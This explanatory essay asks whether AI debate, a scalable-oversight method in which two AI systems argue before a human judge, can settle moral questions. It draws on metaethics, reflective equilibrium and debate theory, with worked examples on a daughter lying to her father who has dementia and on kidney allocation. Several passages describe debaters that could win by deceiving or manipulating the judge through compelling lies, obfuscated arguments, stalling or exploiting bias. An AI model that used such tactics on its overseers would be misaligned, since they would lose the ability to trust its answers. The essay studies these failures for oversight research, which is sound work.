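# Can debate with an AI settle moral questions?

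## What it could mean to settle a value question by argument

People bring moral questions to AI systems and argue with the answers they get. Researchers in AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from doing harm, have proposed a more formal use of argument, in which two AI systems argue for competing answers and a human judge decides between them. The aim is to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Both practices raise the question of whether argument with a machine can settle a moral question or only change somebody's mind, and the answer depends largely on what "settle" means.

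Suppose a woman looks after her father, who has dementia and asks every evening where his wife is. His wife died four years ago. The woman tells an AI system that she has started answering "at the shops", and that she feels guilty because lying is always wrong. The system asks whether she would lie to a man with a knife who wanted to know where her friend was hiding. She says she would. The system replies that lying is therefore not always wrong, and that her real objection must be to lies that harm or exploit the person who hears them. It adds that her lie does neither, while the truth makes her father grieve again each night. She cannot think of an answer. She keeps saying "at the shops" and feels better about it.

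The exchange changed her mood and may have changed her mind. Four other possible results are easy to confuse with one another. The conclusion might be true. It might be what she would believe after thinking the matter through completely. The people the lie concerns might agree to it, including her father and a brother who visits on Sundays and tells him the truth. Or she might only have run out of replies.

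### Four meanings of "settled"

If the conclusion is true, the woman was mistaken before the conversation and is right now, whatever she or her brother thinks. Moral realists make reaching a truth of this kind the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines their view as holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. "She may lie to him" is then the same sort of claim as "the cat is black". Non-cognitivists think that moral sentences are not attempts to state facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* cites A. J. Ayer, for whom "stealing money is wrong" amounted to saying "stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that moral sentences are attempts to state facts but are never true, much as an atheist regards sentences about what God wants. If either group is right,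 no argument can settle a moral question in this sense, because there is no moral truth to reach.

Moral realism does not make it easier to settle moral questions by argument. If moral facts hold independently of what people think, everyone can be wrong about them, so a realist can still doubt that anybody has moral knowledge. For a realist, winning an argument is evidence of moral truth only if good moral arguments tend to lead to moral truths, and that needs a separate defence.

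The conclusion could instead be what this particular woman would believe after full reflection. Her brother might reflect just as carefully and reach the opposite view. Some philosophers tie ethics to a person's own considered attitudes, and for them this is the result that matters. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from the philosopher Sharon Street's version, on which a normative claim (a claim about what someone ought to do or has reason to do) is true if it follows from the practical point of view, meaning the person's own evaluative attitudes. People can still make mistakes on such a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral facts that depend on us to the price of a diamond, which is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. Someone can still know the price, and presumably get it wrong. In the same way, the woman can misjudge what her own commitments imply,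 and an argument can help her see the mistake.

Other philosophers rest ethics on agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes the general idea that normative truths are not independent of "what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice". The best-known recent version is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which the encyclopedia's *Contractualism* sets out in detail. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct that "no one could reasonably reject". Whether a person can reasonably reject a principle depends on how that person's complaint compares with the complaints other individuals would have against the alternatives, not on a vote. Suppose the brother objects that the lie makes him uneasy. If every alternative lays a heavier burden on the father, a reasonable brother withdraws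 the objection. But the father may also have a complaint, and it need not be only about pain. Scanlon allows people to reject a principle because it fails to respect them, and a rule that lets relatives deceive the confused for their own comfort might do that. The two children could therefore agree completely and still be wrong by Scanlon's test. Older theories in the tradition of Hobbes instead rest on the rules that self-interested people would find it to their mutual advantage to accept.

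Leaving someone without a reply is not a goal in any ethical view, but it is the result an argument produces most easily. People fall silent because they are tired, slow, or up against someone who has read more. The woman might remember an hour later that her father, when he was well, made her promise never to humour him. Her silence is evidence that the question has been settled in some better sense only to the extent that a good reply would have come up if one existed.

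Sometimes the side that runs out of replies is also the one the person would reject after careful thought. In a 2018 talk on debate between AI systems, the philosopher Amanda Askell described two systems advising her on which bicycle to buy. One recommends a red road bike and the other a blue fixed-gear bike that costs $100 less. The first points out that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. That matters more to her than the $100 or anything else the second system could truthfully mention, so the second system should concede. The debate then ends at the buyer's own considered view, provided that the systems would have found any better reason and exposed any lie. This example is easier than the case of the father because the buyer already knows how much the hills matter to her, while his case is a dispute about how much honesty matters against relief from grief.

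### Reflective equilibrium

The standard account of what full reflection would involve comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who described the method of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with her considered judgements, which are the moral judgements she makes when she is well informed, is neither frightened nor upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. She then looks for general principles that fit and explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them, and she continues until they agree. This state of agreement is reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers use it far more often than they name it.

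The political theorist Carl Knight (2017) gives a simple example in *Reflective Equilibrium*. Someone holds that lying is always wrong, but also judges that it would not be wrong to lie to save a life. She must either amend the principle to allow lying when a life is at stake, or keep it and conclude, against her first reaction, that even the life-saving lie is wrong. Most people would probably amend the principle, but the conflict alone does not require this. Knight thinks a moral theorist is free to give up a confident judgement because it conflicts with an otherwise compelling principle, whereas a scientist who gave up a confident empirical judgement because it conflicted with a favourite hypothesis would be doing bad science.

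The woman's conversation followed this pattern. The AI system used the case of the man with the knife to create the clash, and then it also proposed the new principle, that lies are wrong when they harm or exploit the hearer. Other principles fit her judgements equally well. She could have said that lying is wrong unless the hearer means to do harm, which excuses lying to the man with the knife and still condemns lying "at the shops". An AI system that picks both the awkward case and the new principle has a large influence on the view a person ends up with, even if she accepts every step.

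Rawls distinguished narrow equilibrium from wide equilibrium. A person reaches narrow equilibrium by smoothing out irregularities in the opinions she already has. To reach wide equilibrium, she must consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant background theories, such as theories of what a person is, and she may have to revise any of her convictions. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete this process, and he did not assume that everyone would reach the same conclusions. Knight treats wide equilibrium as an ideal that helps people choose the least damaging shortcuts. On this view, they should at least consider the most compelling rivals to their view rather than straw men. Critics object that someone who starts with bad judgements may end with bad ones.

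Despite these difficulties, researchers have used reflective equilibrium to say what they want AI systems to learn. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on how people judge arguments, Irving and Askell describe human values as, roughly, whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". The right answer to a value question is then the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding biases. They set aside objective goodness because, they say, philosophers dispute its existence and nobody can yet use it as a training target. They also concede that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for actual people, citing Robert Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone psychological shell. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium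 in LLM Alignment* (2025) likens the cycles of criticism and revision used to train language models to the search for wide equilibrium. This training makes a model's behaviour coherent, but that does not by itself show what its users would think on reflection.

### Three ways of arguing with AI

In a debate, in the technical sense, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, who helped devise the method, discusses moral questions in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). If someone asks the debaters "What should we do?", he says, a good debate has to go into why actions are good, and so into ethics, metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) and strategy. He presents debate as a practical substitute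 for the very long reflection that no single person has time for. On the most favourable reading, the verdict is what the judge would have concluded after considering everything important on either side, though a judge with different values might reach a different conclusion.

A person can also argue with a single AI system or take its advice, as the woman did. She is then both the opponent and the judge, and nobody else is looking for flaws she misses. Whether the conversation brings her closer to her considered view depends heavily on which arguments the system gives her and leaves out.

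In the remaining arrangement, an AI system helps a group find common ground without a contest. It collects the members' views, drafts a statement they might all accept, and revises it in response to their objections. If this works, it produces agreement, but only among the people who took part. The father in the example could hardly take part, so his children might both accept a statement that he could reasonably reject.

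### Why the supervision of AI raises value questions

Scalable oversight methods are ways to supervise AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. These methods must address values as well as facts, because ordinary instructions are full of value words. Askell's example is the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing someone over while shaking hands breaks the rule, but pushing them to the ground out of the path of a car does not. People see the difference at once, but a machine has to learn it. A supervisor who approves or rejects what a system does is therefore constantly answering value questions, most of them easy. They get harder as the system's work goes beyond what the supervisor can follow. Askell imagines a large set of industrial robots whose overall performance no single person could assess. Irving and Askell mention the question of whether a particular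 injury counts as malpractice, which calls for detailed knowledge of medicine and law. It arguably also calls for a view of what doctors owe their patients. If the supervisor's approval no longer matches what people value, the behavior of a system trained on that approval will not match it either.

Supervisors are unreliable even where the task needs no special expertise. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them names that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a response, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. A system that learned from such decisions would learn the bias. Researchers usually cannot test an argument about values, because they have no independent answer to compare the verdict with. They can in this case because most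 people are confident that the name should make no difference, even though nobody knows which applicants deserve a call. If a debater can win by using the name to frighten the judge, Irving counts that as a failure of debate.

Oversight does not require an answer to every value question. Irving and Askell expect people to go on disagreeing even in reflective equilibrium, and they suggest that an AI system that recognises such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable on either side of it, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They admit that this is not always possible, since a driver whose brakes fail must swerve one way or the other. They believe that inaction is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety, but they have not shown this, and the claim looks weaker where delay itself does harm. Their approach also assumes that the system can tell whether people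 have resolved a question or someone has simply stopped replying.

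## How the debate game works and what its winner tells us

A person who stops replying in an argument may only be tired. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, designed a game in which running out of replies should mean more than that. The two debaters are evenly matched, and each keeps going for as long as it has something to say that could change the verdict. The authors, who worked at OpenAI, meant the game as a way to train AI systems. It has five steps:

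1. Both debaters receive a question, such as "Should we interview Eve?", along with Eve's résumé and links to her past work.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The instructions can be as plain as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
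5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Training pushes each debater towards whatever wins most often.

Once a system has learned which answers survive its debates, people can ask it a question and take its answer without running a debate. Unlike trial lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood. But Irving and Askell acknowledge in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the debaters train only to win, and that truth affects their reward only through the judge's decisions.

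The proposal therefore rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues tested this informally with people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and one player has to lie about it. Each player may show the judge a single pixel. The honest player says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar says that it is a blade of grass beside a dog. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar's story has to fit everything the judge might check, so the honest player only needs to find one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

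### One line of argument for a whole tree

The main example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska" and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

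The two debaters never mention most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the price of the flights or the Alaskan summer. All the possible exchanges form a tree, which branches wherever a debater could have said something else, and the full reason for choosing Bali depends on the whole tree. The judge sees only one path through it. That path is still evidence about the rest, because Alice wanted to win and chose the passport as her best argument. If complaining about the heat would have worked better, a strong debater would have done that instead. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can infer that the winner is probably the better player.

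For this to work, the rules must be stricter than those of ordinary conversation. Alice may not switch her answer from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, since that concedes that Bali beats Alaska. A debater also wins by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find this unintuitive. A judge who hears one moving point and one misleading point from the same debater may still believe the moving one.

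### The formula

To find out which questions such a game could answer in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that reads some text and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. H must be fast, in the technical sense that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The debaters have no limit on what they can compute.

Write q for the question. If H works alone, the result is H(q), and it can answer only the easier questions. Now let Alice, who wants a yes, add a statement x. H no longer has to find a solution and only has to recognise one that Alice presents. Then let Bob, who wants a no, reply with a statement y. With best play on both sides, the outcome is

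∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which reads "there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y)". In other words, Alice can open with something that leaves the judge at yes whatever Bob replies. If no such opening exists, Bob has a winning reply to everything Alice could say. Each further turn puts another "there is" or "for all" in front of H.

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. H alone covers P, the problems a computer can solve quickly. One statement from Alice extends this to NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power of that length, the game covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

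Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add and test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test a million. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of these are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start, because then Bob has no wrong half to point to.

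"AI Safety via Debate" presents these results only as analogies, with no expectation that real training will reach all of PSPACE. It also reports one small machine experiment, now of historical interest. An honest program and a lying one took turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which picked the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

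Later theory has reduced the work the judge has to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let one debater write out every step of a long computation while the other points to a wrong step. The judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million steps, they show that the judge needs to read at most 23 binary digits of the transcript.

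### The judge inside the formula

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that for any problem in PSPACE *we can choose* a fast judge such that best play solves the problem. The judge is made to fit the problem. This is easy for prime numbers, because everyone agrees on what a prime is and can build a judge that tests for it. Nobody can build a judge to fit a moral question in the same way without already knowing what the right answer depends on. In a moral debate, the judge is whoever happens to be judging, and the debate gives the answer that this person would accept after both sides had played as well as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show formally that the function the judge computes completely determines the function the debate decides.

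A small tree shows the consequence. Nora and Paul each want a holiday in January, and each judges a debate about it. Nora likes heat and hates the cold, while Paul likes the cold and hates heat. There are two possible answers, each with two truthful objections.

| Answer | Objection | Does Nora still accept the answer? | Does Paul still accept the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | It is far below freezing | No | Yes |
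| Alaska | There are few hours of daylight | Yes | Yes |
| Bali | It is hot and humid | Yes | No |
| Bali | Renewing your passport takes two weeks | Yes | Yes |

For Nora, Bali survives every objection and Alaska does not. For Paul, Alaska survives every objection and Bali does not. The x that makes the formula true is therefore Bali when she judges and Alaska when he does. Suppose that Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali on both occasions. Alice mentions the humidity, Bob mentions the frost, and neither says anything false. Bob wins in front of Nora and Alice wins in front of Paul. (Debaters who knew their judge in advance would both open with the winning destination, and then the difference would show up only when somebody compared the two verdicts.)

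In a longer version of the tree, Irving and Askell have one debater object that Bali is far too hot and the other answer, "You prefer too hot to too cold", which appeals directly to the judge's taste. This is appropriate for a holiday, because the question asks where "I" should go and the answer ought to depend on who asks.

A debate on a moral question can end differently with different judges, even though moral questions aren't usually about the judge's own preferences. Suppose a woman tells her father that his dead wife is at the shops, and she and her brother each judge a debate on whether she may keep doing so. The debaters say only true things: the answer calms him, he would once have hated to be deceived, and he will have forgotten it by morning. If she gives more weight to his relief and her brother gives more to honesty, the debate can end in yes when she judges and no when he does,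 even if both debaters argue as well as possible. Neither verdict has to come from a trick or a factual mistake.

H covers the judge's response to every possible sequence of statements, including moral arguments, and not just the judge's initial opinion. If some argument would persuade the brother, a strong debater will find it and use it. The verdict is therefore closest to one sibling's considered view, not to an agreement between them.

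### Wrong sentiments and undecidable questions

Irving and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to ethics. After describing the cat-and-dog game, they say that a reader could believe in it and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. They ask in particular whether people will be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments".

How worrying this is depends on what makes the sentiment wrong. An employer may be sorting résumés partly by applicants' names without noticing it, and may stop once someone points it out. Debate could correct that error, because this judge is already disposed to change course on hearing the argument. But a sentiment could also be wrong even though no argument would change it. Best play then ends in the wrong answer, and the formula gives no way to detect the error. Irving and colleagues also mention belief bias, the tendency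 to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, which would prevent debate from correcting some otherwise correctable errors as well.

They proposed that researchers test this by picking a subject on which people who answer alone tend to be biased, then measuring how the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three. They listed human experiments on value judgement as future work, and believed that researchers could begin with questions of fairness and bias before AI systems could hold a conversation. The plan looks sound for cases like the names on the résumés, but it could not show whether the sister or the brother is right.

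In the 2018 proposal, the judge should also reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to show the judge an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, even one the judge cannot compare with it. The same rule covers questions that would take too long to debate. If the debaters have 100 moves to settle who wins a complicated game, Alice can claim that 100 moves are too few. They then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to last 100 moves. If she does, she has shown that the question was too long to resolve.

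A debater who pleads ignorance must justify it, because otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues point out that people can detect only one of the two possible failures. They would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice when a debater should have pleaded ignorance and the opponent could not make the case for it.

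This rule lets a moral debate end honestly without a winner on the substance, which seems right for many dilemmas. But the outcome still depends on the judge. The debater who calls the question undecidable will win if the judge cannot compare the father's relief with his dignity, but not if the judge ranks them without hesitation. A ruling that the question cannot be decided is therefore one person's verdict, just as a ruling that she may lie to him would be.

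### When truthful answers win

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked when the most persuasive answer is also the most accurate one. Their model includes both the judge's verdict and a separate measure of how far each answer is from the truth. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the measure could be how dissatisfied the diner would be at each place. Another of their examples is which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, and they warn that on questions like these a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

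They then studied a very simple kind of debate, in which the world is a list of features and each statement reveals the value of one. Nobody lies about a feature, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. The judge starts with accurate expectations about which features are likely and updates them correctly after each statement, but will hear only N statements from each side. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

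Under these conditions, truthful answers win whenever the correct answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone, whatever the other does. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the worst-case error can be as large as the scale allows, and for some questions the average error is half the scale.

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that short debates handle especially badly. The first kind requires more work from one side. Suppose the lie to the father is permissible only if it spares him pain, breaks no promise, deceives nobody else and leaves his trust in his daughter intact. A debater who defends the lie has to establish all four conditions, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. If each side gets three statements, the defender cannot finish. With the second kind, every new statement can reverse the answer, so the judge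 either stays undecided until the end or swings from near-certainty on one side to near-certainty on the other. The third kind lets a debater stall by raising a problem that sounds serious but has a remedy. The opponent spends one or more turns explaining the remedy, and the judge loses patience while the debate is still on a side issue.

Kovařík and Carey also derive a simple test, which is to run the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the outcome changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. We can conclude much less from an unchanged outcome. In the worst case they construct, the answer depends on one more condition than the honest debater can establish, and the debate ends with the maximum error whoever speaks first.

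Some kinds of debate do better than this. If the considerations are independent pieces of evidence, they add up, each debater presents the strongest ones available, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. If each further feature can matter only half as much as the one before, the error shrinks well before the debaters have covered everything. The bound on the error for nine rounds is an eighth of the widest possible gap between answers.

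All of these results assume a judge who knows how the features combine into an answer and only needs to learn which features the world has. The brother and sister are in nearly the opposite position, because they know the same facts about their father but disagree about how much each fact counts. Kovařík and Carey do suggest a way to model a biased judge, but the bias consists of wrong expectations about the world, which is still a factual error. Irving and colleagues let a debater sum up many considerations and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they worried that it might not work in general. Moral considerations may well not combine by addition. For example, a promise never to humour the father might cancel the value of his relief altogether instead of subtracting something from it.

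More recent work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers debaters with limited computing power, who can get away with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate. In this version, Alice has to break her claim into parts, and Bob either disputes one part or shows that the claim is too fragile.

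Suppose she claims that most published papers support some method, and lists two thirds of them as evidence. If no majority really supports it, at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed, so a paper Bob picks at random from her list has at least a one-in-four chance of being a false entry. A few random checks will probably catch her. If she claims instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the method, one false entry would overturn the claim, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let him win by showing how fragile her claim is. Li and colleagues think that people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and collapses if a single step is wrong.

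Under this rule, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, provided that the question breaks down into parts in a way that tolerates some mistakes. The judge's answers are still the fixed standard. But the condition excludes closely balanced questions, including many moral dilemmas. If the case for the daughter's lie only just outweighs the case against it, a debater who defends the lie honestly and correctly could lose simply because the margin is so small.

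## Which parts of a moral disagreement argument can resolve

The daughter and her brother agree on every fact about their father, but few moral disputes are that simple. If they had started arguing on the evening she first said "at the shops", they would probably have disagreed about how the truth affects him, whether each of them treats similar lies alike, what their own principles imply, and how much honesty matters. A debater can help with all of these, but it will run out of reasons to give at a different point in each.

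### Four parts of a dispute

Suppose the brother believes that their father takes the news calmly and forgets it by bedtime. This is a factual claim. One debater can point the judge to the night carer's notes, and the other can reply that the carer only writes notes on bad nights. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, think that honest debaters could help a judge who can check facts but does not know where to look. The chain of reasons ends in evidence the judge can inspect or an expert she has to trust.

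Facts and values do not always separate cleanly. Irving and Askell give the example of a rule that refers to gender, which a machine can follow only if it recognises gender correctly. When Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial gender-recognition software, several products misclassified only 1% of white men but as many as 34% of black women. A sound rule can therefore produce unfair results because of a factual error in applying it. A statement that sounds factual can also depend on a value judgement. The brother could accept every line of the carer's notes and still deny that the father is happier not knowing, because he does not count contentment that rests on a lie as happiness.

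Debate can test whether the daughter's moral judgments are consistent. Last spring she was furious with a nurse who told her father that his tablets were sweets. A debater can compare that lie with her own and ask what makes hers better. She may find a difference, for instance that the nurse lied to save time, and if she considers it relevant, the argument ends there. If she finds none, she has to change her mind about one of the lies, but the inconsistency doesn't show her which.

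People also hold principles without noticing their consequences. The brother says that nobody should ever deceive a person who trusts them, but he has probably not noticed that this forbids him to pretend he likes the scarf his father gave him. The debater asks him to judge a case he had never considered, whereas the daughter had already judged both of hers. AI debaters could be especially useful here because they can search through far more cases than a person would think of, and Irving and Askell expect a strong judge to be able to follow reasoning that she could not have produced herself. The brother can still accept the consequence and stop praising the scarf, which philosophers call biting the bullet.

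That leaves the value premises, the claims about what matters or how much. If a debater asks the brother why honesty matters so much here, he may say that deceiving a man treats him like a child. If she asks why that is bad, he may say that people deserve respect even when they are ill. Eventually he will have no further reason to give, even if he isn't tired. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we cannot derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to justify them by some appeal to human judgement.

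### One kidney, two patients

An example with numbers shows how much a factual correction can do. A hospital has one kidney to transplant. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from it and has waited 1 year. Patient B would gain 8 years and has waited 6. Assume that the judge cares only about years gained and years waited, and gives each patient the score

w × (years gained) + (1 − w) × (years waited)

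where w is a number between 0 and 1. A judge with w = 1 looks only at years gained, and a judge with w = 0 looks only at the queue. A scores 20w + (1 − w), which is 1 + 19w. B scores 8w + 6(1 − w), which is 6 + 2w. A is ahead when 1 + 19w is greater than 6 + 2w, so when w is greater than 5/17, or about 0.29. In plainer terms, A would gain 12 more years than B, and B has waited 5 years longer than A. A judge prefers A if she thinks that a year of life outweighs five months of waiting.

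Two debaters now argue the case, and the one who favours B shows that the estimate of 20 years came from much younger patients and that A would gain only 10. A's score falls to 1 + 9w, so A is ahead only when w is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. To prefer A, the judge must think that a year of life outweighs two and a half years of waiting.

| Judge's w | Scores if A gains 20 years | Kidney goes to | Scores if A gains 10 years | Kidney goes to |
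|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A 4.8, B 6.4 | B | A 2.8, B 6.4 | B |
| 0.5 | A 10.5, B 7.0 | A | A 5.5, B 7.0 | B |
| 0.8 | A 16.2, B 7.6 | A | A 8.2, B 7.6 | A |

The correction changes the answer only for judges whose w lies between 0.29 and 0.71. If a large group of judges had weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 42% of them would switch. All three judges in the table end up with a more accurate view of A's prospects, but only the middle one changes her answer. Before the debate she agreed with the judge who cares most about years gained, and afterwards she agrees with the one who cares most about the queue, so the three still disagree.

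By the same arithmetic, a factual dispute is worth having in front of a given judge only if it could change her decision. If A would gain g years, A is ahead when g is greater than 3 + 5/w. For the judge with w = 0.5, the threshold is 13 years, so a debater who correctly lowers the estimate from 20 years to 15 doesn't change her decision. For the judge with w = 0.2, the threshold is 28 years, so it makes no difference whether A would gain 20 years or 10.

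### What could change the weight

Some of a judge's reasons for her w may rest on facts. Suppose she counts years waited because she believes waiting makes patients sicker. If a debater shows her that B's health has not declined in six years, she has a reason, by her own reasoning, to count B's wait for less. But if she counts waiting because she thinks people who joined the queue earlier should be served earlier, medical records are irrelevant to how much she should count it.

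A debater can also shift w by appealing to a principle she already accepts. She probably agrees that an emergency ward should treat the patients it can help most before those who arrived first. Asking her why a kidney should be any different pushes w towards 1. She might answer that people who wait in an emergency ward usually get treated in the end, while some people on a kidney list die waiting. She again has to judge whether that difference matters.

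The principle also needs independent support. The philosopher Norman Daniels added an independence constraint to reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgements fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the method, the constraint requires that background theories not rest on the same judgements as the principles they support. If the judge's sympathy for B is the only support for a debater's theory of fair queues, the theory adds no support beyond that sympathy. The emergency ward case passes this test because the judge had a view about it before she heard of either patient.

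Comparison cases challenge the choice of w more directly. Suppose the debater for A describes two other patients to the judge with w = 0.5, who now favours B. C would gain 5 years and has waited 1, while D would gain 1 year and has waited 12. With her weight, C scores 3 and D scores 6.5, so D should get the kidney. She recoils from using a kidney for one extra year and says that she would choose C. C scores higher only if w is greater than 11/15, about 0.73, and any such w also gives the original kidney to A.

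The debater for B then describes E, who would gain 20 years and has waited 1, and F, who would gain 18 and has waited 6. She chooses F, because two years on top of 18 seem small next to five extra years of waiting. But F is ahead only if w is less than 5/7 (about 0.71), and any such w gives the kidney to B, so no single w fits both of her choices.

The debaters have now shown her something true about her own views that she didn't know, and neither has said anything false. She can take back her choice of C or her choice of F, or she can give up the score. Perhaps the first few years from a kidney matter more than later ones, which would explain both choices. The choice between A's 10 years and B's 8 would then fall somewhere between the two comparisons, and she would have to think about it again.

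The formula is itself a value assumption. It counts the twentieth extra year as much as the first, lets enough extra years of life outweigh any amount of waiting unless w is 0, and ignores everything else about the patients, such as whether they have small children. Under a different formula, the same fact may make no difference. If judges count no more than 10 years of benefit for anyone, A's gain counts as 10 both before and after the correction, so the correction changes none of their answers. If a judge thinks that anyone who has waited more than five years should go first, she will give B the kidney whatever the debaters discover about A.

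### Beliefs and attitudes

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson described this pattern in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that he, like Ayer, was an emotivist, and so took moral talk to voice approval or disapproval. He distinguished disagreement in belief, about what is the case, from disagreement in attitude, about what to favour or oppose. An Oxford University Press summary of his view says that ethical arguments usually involve both, and that attitudes predominate because they determine which disputed beliefs are relevant and whether the dispute is over. Science can normally settle the disagreement in belief, which may help with the disagreement in attitude, but people who fully agree about the facts may still be in conflict.

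The kidney example fits Stevenson's distinction closely. The judge's w determines whether A's prospects are worth arguing about, and even when everyone accepts the figure of 10 years, the judges with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 still want different things. The distinction also applies within one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson counted a person's uncertainty about a moral issue as a moral problem, alongside disagreements between people. The judge who chose both C and F has such a problem, and more information about kidneys will not solve it.

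Many philosophers deny that moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes. Tersman (2022) sets out the alternative, that moral convictions are beliefs, with the example of Jane, who thinks that eating meat is morally wrong, and Eric, who denies it. If their convictions are beliefs, they cannot both be right, just as they could not both be right if they disagreed about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old. On this view there may be a correct value of w, in which case at least one of the judges with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 is wrong. A debater would still have to use comparison cases, principles and facts to show which one, and both judges may remain unmoved.

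Some who side with Stevenson about moral language also think that moral argument is possible. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) develops an account of ethical argument compatible with expressivism, the modern successor to emotivism. The comparison cases make this at least plausible. The judge who chose C and F had no false belief about any patient, yet she had a good reason to reconsider, because no single weighting is consistent with both choices. Debaters can reason with her about her attitudes as long as some of them conflict. Once a judge's attitudes are all consistent, comparison cases no longer give her a reason to reconsider, and this can happen as easily at w = 0.2 as at w = 0.8.

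### The case for reflective equilibrium, and the objections

Every argument that could move w appealed to something else that the judge accepted. Reflective equilibrium works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the method quotes T. M. Scanlon's description of it as "the only defensible method" and adds a modest argument in its favour. People who have never gone through the process usually have views that cover only a few cases, conflict in some of them, and reflect only a few of the arguments. The views of people who have gone through it are typically more credible, even if they are flawed in other ways.

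Debate looks like a good way to supply material for moral reflection, because each debater has an incentive to look for the case that the judge would find most awkward, which a person reflecting alone may be glad to overlook. Irving and Askell similarly suggest that, when AI systems are trained on human preferences, people may answer "Do you prefer A or B?" less accurately than "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?"

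The most obvious objection is that the judge may start from bad judgements. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral belief matches the belief's credibility. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the extreme example of someone who is calm, well informed and disinterested, but still sure that people are morally required to kill at random. On the standard account, this belief counts as a considered judgement and enters the process with the others.

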